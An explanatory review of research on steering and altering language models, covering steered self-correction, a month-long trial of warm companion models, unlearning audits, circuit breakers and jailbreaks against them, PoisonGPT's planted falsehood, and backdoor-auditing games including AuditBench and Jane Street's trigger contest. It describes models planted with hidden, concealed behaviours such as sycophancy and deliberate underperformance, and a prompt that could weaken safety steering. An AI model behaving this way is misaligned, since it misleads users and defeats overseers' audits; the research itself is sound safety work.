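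Clamping the feature, as Anthropic had done, increased mentions of the tower without making the replies worse. Making the model's choice of words less random and penalising repetition improved fluency. Steering eight features at once worked only slightly better than steering one. This goes against Anthropic's suggestion that a single feature needs an extreme setting because it is only part of a concept. But Louapre's features may have been duplicates, or his search may have missed the best combination of strengths. Even with all these improvements, steering worked less well than prompting.

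Louapre needed a careful search to get a moderately coherent Eiffel Tower model, so Anthropic's choice of feature and the size of its model probably both contributed to the demo's success. He tested only one concept on one small model, so he couldn't separate the two effects.

### When a model corrects itself under steering

Louapre also suggested studying replies in which a steered model backtracks, for instance by claiming to be the Eiffel Tower and then denying it. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026), McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues measured how often this happens. They gave five models 38 prompts asking for explanations of everyday subjects, and steered each reply towards an unrelated feature, such as cookery terms during a question about organising closets. They adjusted the steering strength for each feature until the models' first attempts averaged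 about 30 out of 100 for answering the question. Claude 4.5 Haiku split each reply into attempts wherever the model openly started again, and scored each one.

Llama 3.3 70B started again in 7.4% of 4,877 steered replies and improved on its first attempt in about half of these, so it corrected itself in 3.8% of all replies. Llama 3.1 8B and three Gemma 2 models stayed below 1%. There were no restarts in 7,892 replies without steering. In one case, the researchers asked Llama how to calculate probability while steering it towards body positions. It wrote about standing, sitting and lying, broke off with "Wait, I made a mistake!" and then gave a mostly sound explanation with a stray reference to a law of optics.

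The largest model may have corrected itself most because of its size, its architecture or its training, and five models are too few to tell which. The method also counts only explicit restarts, so it would miss a smaller model that returned to the subject without saying so.

Off-topic text alone can prompt Llama to correct itself, so a correction doesn't show that the model has detected the interference in its activations. McKenzie and colleagues tested this by taking the first 500 to 2,000 characters of steered replies in which Llama had corrected itself and giving them to an unsteered copy as the beginning of its own reply. The unsteered copy started again in 7.0 to 13.5% of cases, depending on the length of the text, compared with 2 to 3% for the steered model in a matched comparison. About 95% of the unsteered copy's corrections succeeded, against about 50% under steering, so steering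 made corrections both rarer and less successful.

The model's behavior after the restart is harder to explain, because it stays closer to the subject even though the steering is still on. In 447 cases, the researchers used a separate scoring scale to compare how relevant the steered model's text was from three starting points. With nothing written beforehand, the text scored 8.7. After an on-topic passage by an unsteered copy, of the same length as the correction, it scored 30.4. The text that naturally followed the model's own correction scored 54.5. Having relevant text to continue from thus accounts for roughly half of the improvement. The rest could come from some internal resistance, or a passage that explicitly rejects the mistake could be a better guide than one that merely avoids it.

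To look for internal causes, the researchers used Ember to find 26 features that respond differently to matching and mismatched pairs of questions and answers. Setting them to zero reduced the restart rate from 7.4% to 5.5%, while zeroing random features did not lower successful corrections. The 26 features contribute to restarts, but most restarts still happened with them set to zero.

Adding one sentence to the prompt had a much larger effect. With an instruction to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off-topic, Llama started again in 31.7% of replies and successfully corrected itself in 14.8%. Such an instruction could help a model resist tampering with its activations, but it could also weaken steering that an operator has added for safety. McKenzie and colleagues tested only irrelevant subjects, so it is unknown whether the instruction would work against a safety measure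 like capping.

The Anthropic researcher Jack Lindsey had tested for detection more directly in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). He added directions for particular concepts to the activations of Claude models and asked the models whether they noticed an injected thought. At the most favourable settings, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials. It sometimes reported the injection before writing anything related to the concept, so in those cases it can't have inferred the injection from its own text. Claude may therefore have a limited ability to detect changes to its activations, even though Llama's restarts don't require such an ability.

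### What casual users found and what researchers found

The clearest discovery by a casual user of these services is a fix for the "berry" answer. A commenter in the discussion of Goodfire's *Play with SAEs on Llama 3* hoped to find out which features jailbreaks activate, but reported no results. Neuronpedia's stored chats may contain better discoveries that nobody has shared or analysed. Based on the public evidence, open sliders are good for teaching people how steering behaves and for finding odd cases that others can investigate.

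Louapre asked a handful of questions on a public website and found that the steering slider's usable range was narrow and changed with the question. But he needed his own copy of the model and hundreds of graded replies to measure that range and compare steering with prompting.

A casual user could also have come across a restart, since well-tuned steering produced one in about one in 14 replies from the largest model. A transcript of it would probably have looked like evidence of self-awareness, but McKenzie and colleagues used an unsteered copy of the model and many controlled comparisons to show that the text alone could cause a restart. They did this with tools that Goodfire had opened to the public, though one of them, Murat Cubuktepe, also co-wrote Goodfire's post on Llama 3.3 70B. Lindsey's experiments, by contrast, required access to Claude's activations, which Anthropic doesn't give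 the public.

The main reasons to offer a public chat service are therefore education and informal fault-finding. An operator can provide both while filtering content, keeping logs and remaining able to close the service. Research like McKenzie and colleagues' is a reason to publish files and a programmable interface, and to keep them available long enough for others to repeat the work. Goodfire has deprecated Ember, so another team would need a different tool to repeat the search for the 26 features.

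Goodfire's filters did little to limit these studies, because none of them needed the withheld features. McKenzie and colleagues consider steering towards harmful content, or towards concepts related to honesty, the most important case still to test. Work on harmful content could justify giving the withheld features to researchers whose purpose the company has checked, without offering them to every visitor. How steering affects the people who talk to the model is a separate question, and studying it requires recruited participants, informed consent and ethics review.

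## Trials in which recruited people talked to steered models

A user with a steering slider can see how the model's replies change, but measuring their effect on the user takes longer and requires comparing people who talked to different versions. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) describes two trials that made this comparison. The researchers, most of them from the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute, used steering to make one model warmer or colder and studied its effects on 3,532 UK adults.

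### A vector for relationship-seeking

They varied a behaviour they call relationship-seeking, which includes humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience, gradual self-disclosure and signs of investment in the user. To find a direction for it, they had three language models write 5,510 test cases, each pairing a relationship-seeking reply with a relationship-avoiding one. Another model graded the cases, and the researchers kept the 89% that scored at least 7 out of 10.

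They then trained the vector instead of averaging activations. Suppose the software adds the vector v to the activations, multiplied by d, which is randomly 1 or −1. Let Δ(d) be how much more this raises the log-probability of the relationship-seeking reply than that of the avoiding one. Training looks for the v that maximises the average of

log σ(dβΔ(d))

Here σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β, set at 0.1, controls how far the steered model may depart from the original. The result improves if adding the vector favours the warm reply when d is 1, or if subtracting it favours the cold reply when d is −1, so a single vector can push the model either way.

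The researchers trained vectors at several layers of two Llama models and chose one at layer 31 of Llama-3.1-70B, which gave the best balance between control and coherence. The trials used steering strengths of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. In a calibration study with 297 people, relationship-seeking rose steadily with steering strength, while coherence showed no significant trend. At these strengths, scores on benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics mostly stayed within 2 to 5% of the original model's.

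Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user, rose on a benchmark from 36.9% at a steering strength of −1.5 to 88.6% at 1.5. Participants with a warmer model therefore probably also had a more sycophantic one, so the trials can't separate the effects of warmth and sycophancy.

The steering strengths used in the trials produce behavior close to what people already meet in ordinary chatbots. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking had risen by about one point a year on a ten-point scale. The median 2025 model was as relationship-seeking as their Llama model steered at a strength of 0.27.

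### Why they steered instead of prompting

In most of the benchmark comparisons described earlier, prompting expressed a concept better than steering did. *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (2025) found that prompts containing a few examples also expressed personality traits better than steering vectors did. A trial also requires that participants can't change the treatment the researchers assigned to them.

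Kirk and colleagues had simulated users ask the model halfway through a conversation to change its manner, for example to "act more like a tool". When the users asked for less warmth, the scores of models whose manner had been set by a prompt fell by 3.9 to 4.5 points on the ten-point scale, which removed almost all of the treatment's effect. The steered model's score changed by less than 0.25 points. A user's request can override a system prompt, but the software adds the steering vector regardless of what the user writes.

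Unsteered Llama was also easy to redirect, shifting by 4.2 points. The main analysis therefore compares participants whose model had a positive steering strength with those whose model had a negative one, and leaves out the group at zero.

Steering also gave finer control over the dose. Each unit of strength raised the steered Llama's score by 2.39 points and lowered its coherence by about 0.2 points, while equivalent prompts raised the score by 1.83 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.78 for GPT-4o. The researchers didn't give the same prompts to Llama, so the comparison can't separate the effect of steering from differences between the models. They also report the test with simulated users at strengths of ±1.5, stronger than any used in the trials, which leaves less certainty about how well the vector would hold at 0.5.

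### A month of daily conversations

In the main trial, 2,026 adults, chosen to match the UK census, talked to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person a steering strength, a subject (either personal and emotional matters or UK politics) and a model with or without memory of earlier chats. Eighty-nine percent completed the trial. Another 1,506 people from the same pool had one conversation and answered questions a month later.

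The table compares people in the main trial who talked to the warmer models with those who talked to the colder ones. All outcomes are on scales from 0 to 100.

| Outcome | Difference in points |
|---|---|
| Likeability | +7.40 |
| Engagement | +5.44 |
| Helpfulness | +0.22 (not significant) |
| Feeling understood by the model | +10.34 |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.04 |
| Reliance on the model | +2.71 |
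| Willingness to share personal information | +2.47 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.83 |
| Seeing the model as a friend more than a tool | +14.48 |
| Impression that AI seems conscious | +11.01 |
| Belief that AI really is conscious | +4.93 |

The averages don't show that the warmer models' advantage in engagement shrank from 11 points after the first conversation to 4 points by the twentieth session. This was partly because people tired of the warm models and partly because they came to like the cold ones more.

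Kirk and colleagues also measured attachment by asking participants each week how sad they felt when the conversations ended. This "separation distress", by contrast, rose by an average of 1.92 points a week across all groups, and faster among people with warmer models. Over the same weeks, participants felt less and less understood. The researchers compare this with a pattern from addiction research, in which people keep wanting something they enjoy less. However, most of the rise in distress came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the model. With four weekly measurements, it is hard to tell a steadily growing attachment from a reaction to the end of the study.

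Engagement, attachment, the sense of friendship and the wish for future companionship all peaked around a steering strength of 0.5. At 1, the strongest setting, participants liked the model less. Poor coherence is an unlikely reason, given the calibration study, and Kirk and colleagues suggest that people recoil when a machine claims too much emotion or experience. A milder setting was therefore not always safer in this trial.

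The researchers also grouped participants by whether their individual trends rose or fell. For 23.4%, liking fell while separation distress rose. They estimate that this pattern would appear in one additional person for every 20 who talked to a warm model instead of a cold one, and one for every 12 if the warm model also discussed emotional subjects and the cold one politics. Because the grouping ignores the size of the trends, it includes people whose feelings hardly changed, and it does not diagnose dependence. In a separate analysis of the size of the trends, the researchers also found a wider gap between wanting and liking among people in the companionship conditions.

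### Behaviour, wellbeing and beliefs about consciousness

Most of these results are self-reported. To measure behaviour, the researchers told participants at the end that the servers would shut down, and let them either say goodbye to the model or finish immediately. Saying goodbye took extra time for the same pay. After a month, 43.9% said goodbye, compared with 28.0% of those who had talked to the model only once. The researchers didn't randomly assign people to one study or the other, so the extra conversations may not explain the whole difference.

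In the month-long trial, goodbyes were most common with moderately warm models. Many people also said goodbye to the coldest model, so warm and cold models didn't differ significantly overall. Kirk and colleagues think these people may have been curious about how it would answer. Of those who said goodbye to the coldest model, 15.8% felt more negative towards it afterwards, compared with 2.0 to 3.5% at the other steering strengths.

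Participants also talked with the model about moral dilemmas and about whether to donate part of a £5 bonus to charity. The researchers left those results for a separate paper, so the only published effects on behaviour concern the goodbyes.

The warmer models improved people's mood immediately after a conversation by 2.89 points more than the colder ones did, but this advantage shrank over the month. The warmer models had no measurable effect on emotional health (depression, anxiety and general wellbeing combined) or social health (loneliness and social connection combined).

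The subject of the conversations mattered more. After a month, people who had discussed personal matters had slightly worse emotional health than those who had discussed politics, by 0.09 standard deviations. The personal group's emotional health was about the same as that of people who had only one conversation, while the political group's was better. Kirk and colleagues therefore describe personal conversations as a missed benefit rather than a direct harm, though this again depends on a comparison between the two studies. Discussing personal matters also raised reliance by 8.61 points, about three times the effect of steering. Giving the model a memory made little difference to most outcomes.

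The steering also affected what participants believed about AI in general. The researchers asked questions such as whether AI has feelings, is aware of itself or experiences pain. Most people remained sceptical, but those who had used warmer models were less so. Nobody had steered the model specifically towards claims about AI consciousness. The change probably came from spending a month with a system that spoke as if it had feelings and a past. A developer who checked only whether the vector produced the intended manner would have missed it.

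Some groups responded more strongly than others. Heavy AI users scored 19.9 points higher on the intention to seek AI companionship than people who had rarely or never used AI, even after adjustment for the version they had talked to. The researchers then tested whether any group was especially sensitive to the combination of a warm model and emotional subjects. None of the 104 tests was significant after correction, so these groups seem to respond more to AI conversations in general.

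### Why a short test would have missed these effects

A developer who asked people to rate one conversation would have measured the warm models when people found them most appealing. Kirk and colleagues point out that companies commonly train models on this kind of rating. The five versions scored almost the same on the usual capability benchmarks, so those would not have revealed a problem either.

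In the study of single conversations, people who had talked to a warm model were no more likely a month later to want AI companionship or to believe in AI consciousness than those who had talked to a cold one. The changes in these attitudes in the main trial required repeated conversations, so even a very large test with one session per person would probably have missed them.

Gausen, a colleague of several of the researchers at the AI Security Institute, gives a broader reason in *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*. Automated tests examine what a model writes, but its influence also depends on the reader, the setting and the length of exposure. A simulated user can keep a conversation going for many turns, but it has no loneliness score to measure before and after. Logs from a deployed model record real people over long periods, but people who choose a warm chatbot may differ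 from those who don't, a problem that random assignment removes.

### When people and automatic graders agree

Automatic graders can still replace people for some narrower questions. In *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026) collected over 7,000 ratings from 190 people on how emotional and easy to understand a steered model's texts were. The participants read finished texts and did not talk to the model.

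The researchers, from the German Aerospace Center, used labelled Reddit comments to build vectors for six emotions, which they added at every layer of the model. They chose Llama-3-8B-Lexi-Uncensored, a public modification of Llama 3, because it had responded better to steering than the standard model in early tests. Each participant read the replies to one of 19 prompts, such as a request for a fairy tale, at eight steering strengths from 0 to 0.35. Participants rated each reply from 0 to 7 for each emotion and for clarity. A classifier also scored the replies for emotion.

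| Target emotion | People's rating, unsteered | People's rating at 0.35 | Correlation with the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disgust | 0.75 | 4.86 | 0.985 |
| Fear | 0.85 | 4.80 | 0.973 |
| Sadness | 1.35 | 3.54 | 0.971 |
| Joy | 2.57 | 3.83 | 0.813 |
| Anger | 0.91 | 3.10 | 0.758 |
| Surprise | 1.47 | 1.18 | 0.157 |

The average correlation is 0.776. In their abstract, Diallo and colleagues present this figure as agreement about text quality, but they calculated it from the emotion ratings. Each correlation compares only eight averages, one for each steering strength, so it shows that the two sets of scores tended to rise together but gives little evidence of whether the classifier could grade a single text. People agreed only modestly about individual texts, although averages over ten raters were fairly reliable for every emotion except surprise.

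The graders were weakest on side effects. When the researchers steered towards fear, people also noticed more sadness, but the classifier's scores for other emotions generally stayed flat or fell. People found texts steered towards anger angrier, more disgusted and sadder, but the classifier's anger score hardly rose, and much of the change showed up as disgust. A developer who relied on the classifier could have concluded that the anger vector didn't work.

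Clarity held steady up to a steering strength of about 0.15, then declined at a rate that depended on the emotion. For disgust, people's clarity rating fell from 5.70 at 0.15 to 4.97 at 0.20 and 2.77 at 0.35. For anger, it was still 4.10 at the highest strength. The language model that wrote the texts also graded their clarity, and its scores began to fall at about the same point as people's, so automatic grading seems adequate for finding roughly where steering starts to damage the text.

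One of Diallo and colleagues' examples contradicts their comparison of style to a filter that changes the phrasing and leaves the facts alone. Asked to describe a family's day in the 1980s, the unsteered model wrote about bacon, board games and television. When steered towards anger at 0.2, the model described children who wore the same clothes every day because their parents couldn't afford new ones. Neither the emotion scale nor the clarity scale could measure this change in the story.

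### Misuse, rare harms and people outside the study

Trials like these measure average effects on cooperative people. Participants in the month-long trial discussed set subjects in short sessions for a fixed wage, and they could not change the vector. They had little reason to look for harmful uses of the model, so finding none would not show what a motivated person might do with it. Kirk and colleagues also acknowledge that unpaid users might abandon the colder models before they came to like them.

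A trial of 2,026 people is too small to reliably detect rare harms. If a harm affected one user in 10,000, the trial would have about an 18% chance of including even one case, and one case couldn't show which steering strength caused it. Kirk and colleagues mention lawsuits over the deaths of young chatbot users. Their trial found no direct harm, but this doesn't contradict the claims in those lawsuits, because the trial included only adults and its safeguards should have made severe outcomes less likely than in ordinary use.

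The results may also differ in other countries, over longer periods or with more capable models. The researchers chose each participant's steering strength, whereas users of a public tool choose their own. *Steerable Chatbots* (2025) explored user control by giving people several ways to personalise a steered Gemma model. One method adjusted the steering strength based on users' choices between pairs of replies, and another used the sentiment of their messages. The replies tended to match participants' stated preferences. It would take a longer study to learn whether people would steer a companion towards the setting that creates the most attachment.

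### Consent, monitoring and debriefing

Kirk and colleagues obtained ethics approval and informed consent, and monitored participants' welfare throughout. They gave participants a "Report Harm" button and debriefed them. Debriefing matters particularly in such a trial, because telling people beforehand that their model is unusually warm could change how they respond to it.

Diallo and colleagues ran a lower-risk study with simpler arrangements for participants. Before asking for consent, they told participants what the study involved, how their data would be used and that thinking about emotions might cause discomfort. The researchers encouraged breaks and answered messages through the recruitment site. Participants received a completion code and payment at the end, and the published procedure mentions no debriefing.

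The public demos relied mainly on labels to protect users. Users of Golden Gate Claude knew which concept Anthropic had turned up, which is more than participants in a blinded trial usually learn. But they only had to click a logo to start, which is much less than informed consent to a study, and there is no public record that Anthropic checked on their welfare or followed up with them afterwards. Goodfire's filters could catch dangerous requests but could not detect that a user was slowly becoming attached to a model, and Neuronpedia's published rules describe no welfare checks.

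A label was probably enough for a model that kept talking about a bridge and was available for a day. It would protect people less well from a warm companion they use every day, because the effects in the month-long trial built up gradually and participants might not have connected them with the model. Kirk and colleagues have published their code and data, and Llama's weights are public, so others can build a similar companion and offer it without any of the trial's protections.

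## Altered models published for outsiders to test

Some developers have published altered models and invited strangers to search for their faults, rather than recruiting people for a trial. How much anyone learned has depended on what the developers claimed, what they gave outsiders to work with and how they decided who was right.

### A model trained to forget Harry Potter

In October 2023, Microsoft published a version of Llama-2-7B-Chat that its researchers had trained to forget the Harry Potter books. Removing specific knowledge from a trained model, called unlearning, could help developers that have trained on copyrighted or private text, because retraining without that text is expensive. The original model took over 184,000 GPU-hours to train. *Who's Harry Potter?* (Eldan and Russinovich, 2023) reported that about one GPU-hour of fine-tuning effectively erased the model's ability to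 recall the books.

Eldan and Russinovich estimated what a model that had not been trained on the Harry Potter books would write next, and trained their model to match those predictions. The more obvious method is to penalise the model whenever it predicts the books' text correctly, but most words in a novel are ordinary English. A penalty for completing "Hello. My name is" with "Harry" would mostly damage the model's ability to use the phrase "my name is".

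They first trained a copy of the model further on the books. Any word whose score rose in the copy was probably specific to Harry Potter. If b is the original model's score for a possible next word and c is the copy's score, the target score is

b − 5 × max(0, c − b)

Suppose "Ron" scores 10 in the original model and 12 in the copy, while "Tom" scores 7 in both. The formula lowers "Ron" to 0 and leaves "Tom" at 7, so the model learns to write "Tom". The formula didn't work for names the model already knew so well that more training barely raised their scores, so the researchers had GPT-4 list about 1,500 terms from the books and suggest neutral replacements, such as "Skyball" for Quidditch. They ran the original model on the text with those terms replaced and used its scores as b.

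The resulting model completed "Harry Potter's two best friends are" with "a talking cat and a dragon". On 300 prompts designed to reveal knowledge of the books, its familiarity score fell from 0.290 to 0.007, while its accuracy on seven general benchmarks dropped by at most 2.6 percentage points. Eldan and Russinovich had already found a few leaks, such as the model naming Hogwarts when asked for fictional schools. They compared checking for leftover knowledge to jailbreaking and acknowledged that their prompts could miss what a determined attacker would find. They put the model on Hugging Face's model-sharing site for others to challenge.

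### What outsiders found in it

Four months later, Lynch, Guo and colleagues took up the invitation in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (2024). On their version of the familiarity test, the altered model scored 77% lower than the original. They then ran eight other tests.

| Test | Result for the altered model |
|---|---|
| Prompts in Spanish and Russian | Less familiar with the books than the original, which also did poorly |
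| Jailbreak prompts | Familiarity rose modestly |
| Opening lines or a plot summary in the prompt | Familiarity rose |
| Fine-tuning on 8,000 sentences from the books | Familiarity came close to the original model's starting level |
| Trivia questions | Better than the original on short answers, slightly worse on two-choice questions |
| Reading answers from the activations | As accurate as with the original on easy questions |
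| Telling the original model to feign ignorance | Less effective than the unlearning |
| Related subjects | Familiarity fell for English mythology and the making of the films |

The trivia result is the strongest evidence against Microsoft's claim. A model gets a high familiarity score by writing words specific to Harry Potter, and Microsoft's fine-tuning had taught it to avoid those words. Lynch and colleagues suspected that this test favored the method, so they switched to questions about the plot and characters, and much of the apparent forgetting disappeared. The result from later fine-tuning on 8,000 sentences from the books is weaker evidence, because those sentences can teach a model new facts as well as bring back old ones.

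Unlearning left the model less familiar with the books than the original under every prompt Lynch and colleagues tried, and it worked better than simply giving the model an instruction. Their results in Russian seem to conflict with *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024), which found that questions in Russian easily drew out facts about Harry Potter after unlearning. Both can be true, since Lynch and colleagues averaged over many prompts and the other paper gives individual examples. Those examples would still be a concern for a developer who promised that the books were gone.

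Other testers looked at what the model wrote in place of the missing facts. In a comparison in *The Frontier of Data Erasure* (2024), it answered one question by saying that Rowling had not written the Harry Potter series, and another by saying that the series did not exist. The model had been trained to produce plausible alternatives, which taught it to make false statements when it could have admitted ignorance.

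Informal testers also make mistakes. *The Boy Who Survived* (2024) argues that removing Harry Potter from a model is "harder than reported". Its acknowledgements include an apology to the novelist Jasper Fforde, whom the tester had mistaken for one of the model's inventions. Anyone judging leaks by hand has to know the subject well enough to distinguish retained knowledge from fabrication.

Later audits found similar weaknesses in methods meant to remove dangerous knowledge. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (2024) tested two such methods. Simple changes to the prompts raised accuracy on the supposedly forgotten material by up to 1,750% from a low starting point, and further training on harmless data also restored the knowledge. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes an audit that restored accuracy on hazardous biology questions to 64.7%, compared with 64.4% before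 unlearning. The audit concluded that current methods mainly hide knowledge, much as ordinary safety training does.

Researchers have since built these objections into their tests. *Harry Potter is Still Here!* (2025) searched automatically for prompts that make unlearned models mention the books, and used a model never trained on them as a reference. This is a better standard than the original model, because even a model never trained on the books may guess some answers. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) argues that multiple-choice tests miss some failures and that evaluators should also test free-form answers. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) scores each method by the most successful of several jailbreaks, and separately tests knowledge closely related to the forgotten subject. Microsoft's release was useful even though its main claim did not hold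 up, because it gave critics a model on which to develop such tests.

### Cygnet and the circuit breakers

Microsoft trained its model on words, while Gray Swan AI, an AI security company, trained its Cygnet models on activations to make them resist harmful requests. Ordinary safety training teaches a model to refuse, but a user who gets past the refusal may still obtain the harmful reply. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) tried to disrupt the activations that produce the harmful reply, whatever the prompt.

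They used two sets of text, one of harmful replies and one of ordinary conversations and refusals. For each harmful text, let h be the original model's activations and h' those of the model in training. The training reduces

max(0, cos(h, h'))

where cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. An activation of (2, 1) might become (−1, 2), for instance. For ordinary text, the training instead reduces the distance between h and h', so that normal behaviour survives. At first only the harmful texts count, and by the end the two goals have equal weight. Ablation removes the same direction on every input, whereas this training tries to move the activations only when the text is harmful.

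Cygnet combines circuit breakers with other changes to the activations of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Zou and colleagues measured compliance rates in ten tests, one with plain requests and nine with attacks.

| Measure | Original model | With circuit breakers | Cygnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance with plain requests | 12.4% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| Average compliance over ten tests | 38.1% | 3.8% | 0.8% |
| Highest compliance in any test | 91.2% | 9.6% | 7.9% |
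| Conversation benchmark (MT-Bench) | 8.05 | 8.00 | 8.21 |

Cygnet complied with no harmful requests in nine of the tests, and the exception was an attack that Zou and colleagues consider unrealistically strong. They also compared circuit breakers with adversarial training, which trains a model on known attacks. On a Mistral model, adversarial training cut average compliance from 76.7% to 31.7% but lowered the conversation score from 7.60 to 6.00. Circuit breakers cut compliance to 9.8% and left the score at 7.53.

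Gray Swan opened Cygnet to public attack and published code for circuit breakers. The following month, *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) reported a 100% attack success rate against circuit-breaker models. In the corresponding test, Zou and colleagues had measured 9.6% for Llama and 15.7% for Mistral. Schwinn cautions that the result might not carry over to more realistic attacks, but sees it as part of an old pattern in which researchers overestimate new defences because they haven't attacked them hard enough.

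Schwinn's figure isn't a public success rate against Cygnet, and any such rate would be hard to compare with the paper's. Zou and colleagues ran a fixed set of requests, mostly with existing attacks. Members of the public can adapt to the defence and keep trying, and only one of them has to succeed. If each independent attempt had a 0.1% chance, 1,000 attempts would produce at least one success about 63% of the time. A report that someone had broken Cygnet would therefore be consistent with the paper's near-zero rates. To learn more, a reader would need to know how many attempts were made and whether the successful requests were as harmful as those in the paper.

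### PoisonGPT's false fact

Unlike Microsoft and Gray Swan, which told the public what they had changed, Mithril Security hid its change. The company was developing a tool to prove where a model comes from. In *PoisonGPT*, Huynh and Hardouin describe editing GPT-J-6B, an open-weight model from the research group EleutherAI, to name Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon. In 2023 they uploaded the edited model to Hugging Face under the name "EleuterAI", without the "h".

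They used Rank-One Model Editing, a published technique that changes one association by adding to the weights a matrix built from two vectors. The weight edit that removes refusal has the same mathematical form, but it affects every input on which the refusal direction is active, while the moon edit should affect only text about its subject.

Huynh and Hardouin wanted to show that a model edited to state a falsehood could pass a platform's checks. Their edited model's accuracy on ToxiGen, which tests how models handle toxic language, differed from the original's by only 0.1%. But a toxicity benchmark couldn't be expected to detect a false claim about an astronaut, and they report no measurements to support their claim that the model's other facts stayed the same. They did show that someone with few resources can plant a false statement in a working model, and that passing an unrelated benchmark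 is no evidence that a model hasn't been altered this way.

Mithril had even less evidence that the name would deceive people. According to Vice's *Researchers Demonstrate AI 'Supply Chain' Disinfo Attack With 'PoisonGPT'* (2023), users downloaded the model over 40 times before Hugging Face disabled the page. Huynh told Vice he was "pretty sure" that these users knew about the edit and wanted to study it. If he was right, the experiment deceived no one into using the model. Mithril had no way to identify any users it might have misled.

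The page warned visitors that it did not belong to the real EleutherAI and that the model was for research only, but it didn't mention the false fact. Mithril had been in contact with Hugging Face beforehand but had not said it would upload the model. Hugging Face's spokesperson, Brigitte Tousignant, responded that intentionally deceptive content broke the site's rules and that Mithril's framing worked as an advertisement, but she agreed that current ways of examining models can miss important behaviour.

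In Mithril's defence, the likely harm was small, since GPT-J was a weak model and the falsehood was easy to check. Security researchers also sometimes have to deceive people to learn how they behave when nobody has warned them. But Mithril didn't need a false name for the technical demonstration, and using one produced no usable data about behaviour. It was therefore hard to justify misleading users by borrowing another organisation's reputation. Mithril could have told Hugging Face first and published the model under its own name, as it did afterwards. The model still appears on Mithril Security's Hugging Face page, along with one called "falcon-7b-backdoor".

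A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes three measurable signs that a model has one. The goal is a scanner that works without prior knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour, which anyone who downloads a stranger's model would lack.

### AuditBench: hidden behaviours for auditors

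Researchers have also planted behaviours in models to find out whether auditors can discover them. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes two of these auditing games from 2025, both with human teams. In one, three of four teams found a hidden objective. In the other, ordinary chat access wasn't enough to identify deliberately underperforming models. Human teams can't repeat a game once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger set of models and used an AI agent as the auditor.

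Researchers trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each to have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, subtly favouring Russia's interests, or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. They trained each behaviour using either conversations that demonstrated it or 40,000 documents that described it. They then used one of two methods to train each model not to admit to its behaviour, which gave one model for each combination (14 × 2 × 2).

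The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and submitted ten guesses about its planted behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was correct. With ordinary chat, the auditor succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best additional tool, which automatically produced many varied prompts and returned the model's continuations, raised this to 58.0%. How the researchers had trained the models mattered just as much, with average success across all tools ranging from 51.3% for the easiest group of models to 22.2% for the hardest.

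Steering the models towards honesty lowered the auditor's success rate to 22.3%. The steered models often reported faults they didn't have, and the auditor wasted time on false leads. Goodfire's autoencoder features gave little benefit overall, but with a model trained to be sceptical of AI regulation, they raised the auditor's successes from 1 to 8 out of 16 runs. Two tools that didn't use the activations reached 15.

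These figures describe one AI agent, and there is no comparable count for the public. The agent also got ten guesses per run, which is generous. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow training may leave traces that make planted behaviours easier to find than natural ones. But the agent got no credit for discovering a real fault in the original Llama model. They published the models, training data and scoring method, so anyone can test a new tool on the same problems. Human auditors who have read the published answers can no longer be fairly tested on these models.

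### Jane Street's puzzle

In February 2026 the trading firm Jane Street launched a contest with three altered copies of DeepSeek-V3, each with a hidden trigger, and a smaller warm-up model. It kept the answers secret while outsiders searched for them. According to *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, an account by two entrants, participants received the complete weights and an API that returned replies and activations. The organisers apparently spent 20,000 GPU-hours planting the backdoors.

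About 100 people entered. When Jane Street announced the results on 12 May, outsiders had found two of the four behaviours.

| Model | Trigger | Hidden behaviour | Entrants who found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | First 15 digits of π | Spells out the golden ratio in English | About 15 |
| Model 1 | A starting grid for the Game of Life, a simulation of cells that live or die | Works out the next grid | 3 |
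| Model 2 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | None |
| Model 3 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | None |

One entrant had been certain that he had found all four triggers, and another participant replied, "yep, u completely solved the challenge". His write-up, *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge* (Kruger, 2026), described six weeks of work with more than 5,000 logged tests, rented GPUs and a panel of five AI models that debated the strategy. Kruger thought the trigger for model 1 was a note giving the date as October 2025. With that note, the model wrote "I hate you" 100 times when asked, which it otherwise refused to do.

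When the answers came out, Kruger added a correction under his post saying he had been wrong about every model. He now thinks the models had just been going along with his prompts, as many chat models do. He had come close to the right answer for model 1, though. When he compared its weights with the original's, he found many full stops and capital Os, the characters that make up the Game of Life grid, but he dismissed them as noise and pursued "October" because it looked more meaningful.

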